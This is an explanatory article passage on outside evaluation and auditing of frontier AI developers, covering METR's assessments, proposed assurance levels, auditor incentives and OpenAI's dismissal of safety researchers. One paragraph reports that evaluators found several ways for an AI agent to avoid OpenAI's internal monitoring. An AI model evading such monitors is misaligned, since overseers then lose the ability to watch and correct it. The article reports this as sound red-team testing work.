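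Companies also have a legitimate reason to be careful about access, since every outsider who holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they did not access any sensitive information.

Critics also accuse evaluators of ideological bias. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and people who choose such work were often already worried about AI. String theory has the same selection effect, since it attracts people who find it promising, so the charge deserves to be taken seriously. But METR's record doesn't fit a simple version of it. METR agreed three times that the risk from an Anthropic model was very low, and it found in its 2025 experiment that AI made programmers slower.

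The November finding is harder to defend in this way, because someone worried about AI might expect to find a rapid speed-up. METR did write that it would have considered a large acceleration surprising beforehand, and Anthropic broadly agreed with the result. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it may have welcomed the finding. Their agreement would be more convincing if one of them had wanted a different answer. For the same reason, it would help if a reviewer sceptical of fast AI progress examined the unredacted evidence.

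### Auditors and levels of assurance

A verdict from an evaluator that spent months inside a company deserves more weight than one from an evaluator that read a few documents, but newspaper reports may describe both as "independent reviews". In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to mark the difference:

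- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems within a limited time, in which the auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them.
- Level 2 takes the auditors further into the company's unpublished information and its practices.
- Level 3 demands enough independent checking that the auditors no longer have to assume the company is honest.
- Level 4 is continuous verification, designed to withstand even a determined attempt to deceive the auditors.

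Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The highest levels need technology that doesn't exist yet. METR's 2025 review looks most like level 1, since it wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game it. The November assessment went much deeper, but Anthropic's staff still collected much of the data.

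Some evaluators test a company's safeguards directly, so they depend less on what the company tells them. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks trying to get past the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs when the tests began. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. An outside test can improve safety even if the public never learns enough to judge the result.

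Outside audits may soon become routine. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors a month before those standards are set. A promise to hire an auditor also leaves open how much the auditor will see and who may read the findings.

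An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

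The same changes could work for AI, although a judgement about a model's hidden goals is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke. Somebody other than the companies would also have to run the system. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes one proposal from Byrne's committee for a British regulator with legal powers to demand independent verification of safety claims. The committee had heard that evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that companies still judge whether their models meet their own safety thresholds.

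### Whether insiders can speak to evaluators

Evaluators learn much of what they know about a company from its employees, so they also depend on how freely those employees can talk. Former employees told Byrne's committee that contracts, commercial pressure and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR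 was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI would probably have described the dismissals as a breach of its rules whether or not it wanted to silence critics, and the researchers would probably have objected either way, so both sides' general statements are weak evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, if the researchers shared something the rules forbade while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. To settle the question, someone independent would need to see the rules, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

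METR and Redwood published their critical findings about OpenAI's monitoring 13 days after the announcement, so the company had not shut out criticism altogether. But the dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because staff who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will tend to say less. If each of the dam owner's 50 employees had a 0.5% chance of speaking out in a given year instead of 2%, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 64% to about 22%.

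If a company wants people to believe its evaluators, it can reduce this fear by putting in writing what staff may discuss with them and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Evaluators can help by choosing whom to interview and keeping the names private. When METR sought interviews in 2025, Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but also let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees.
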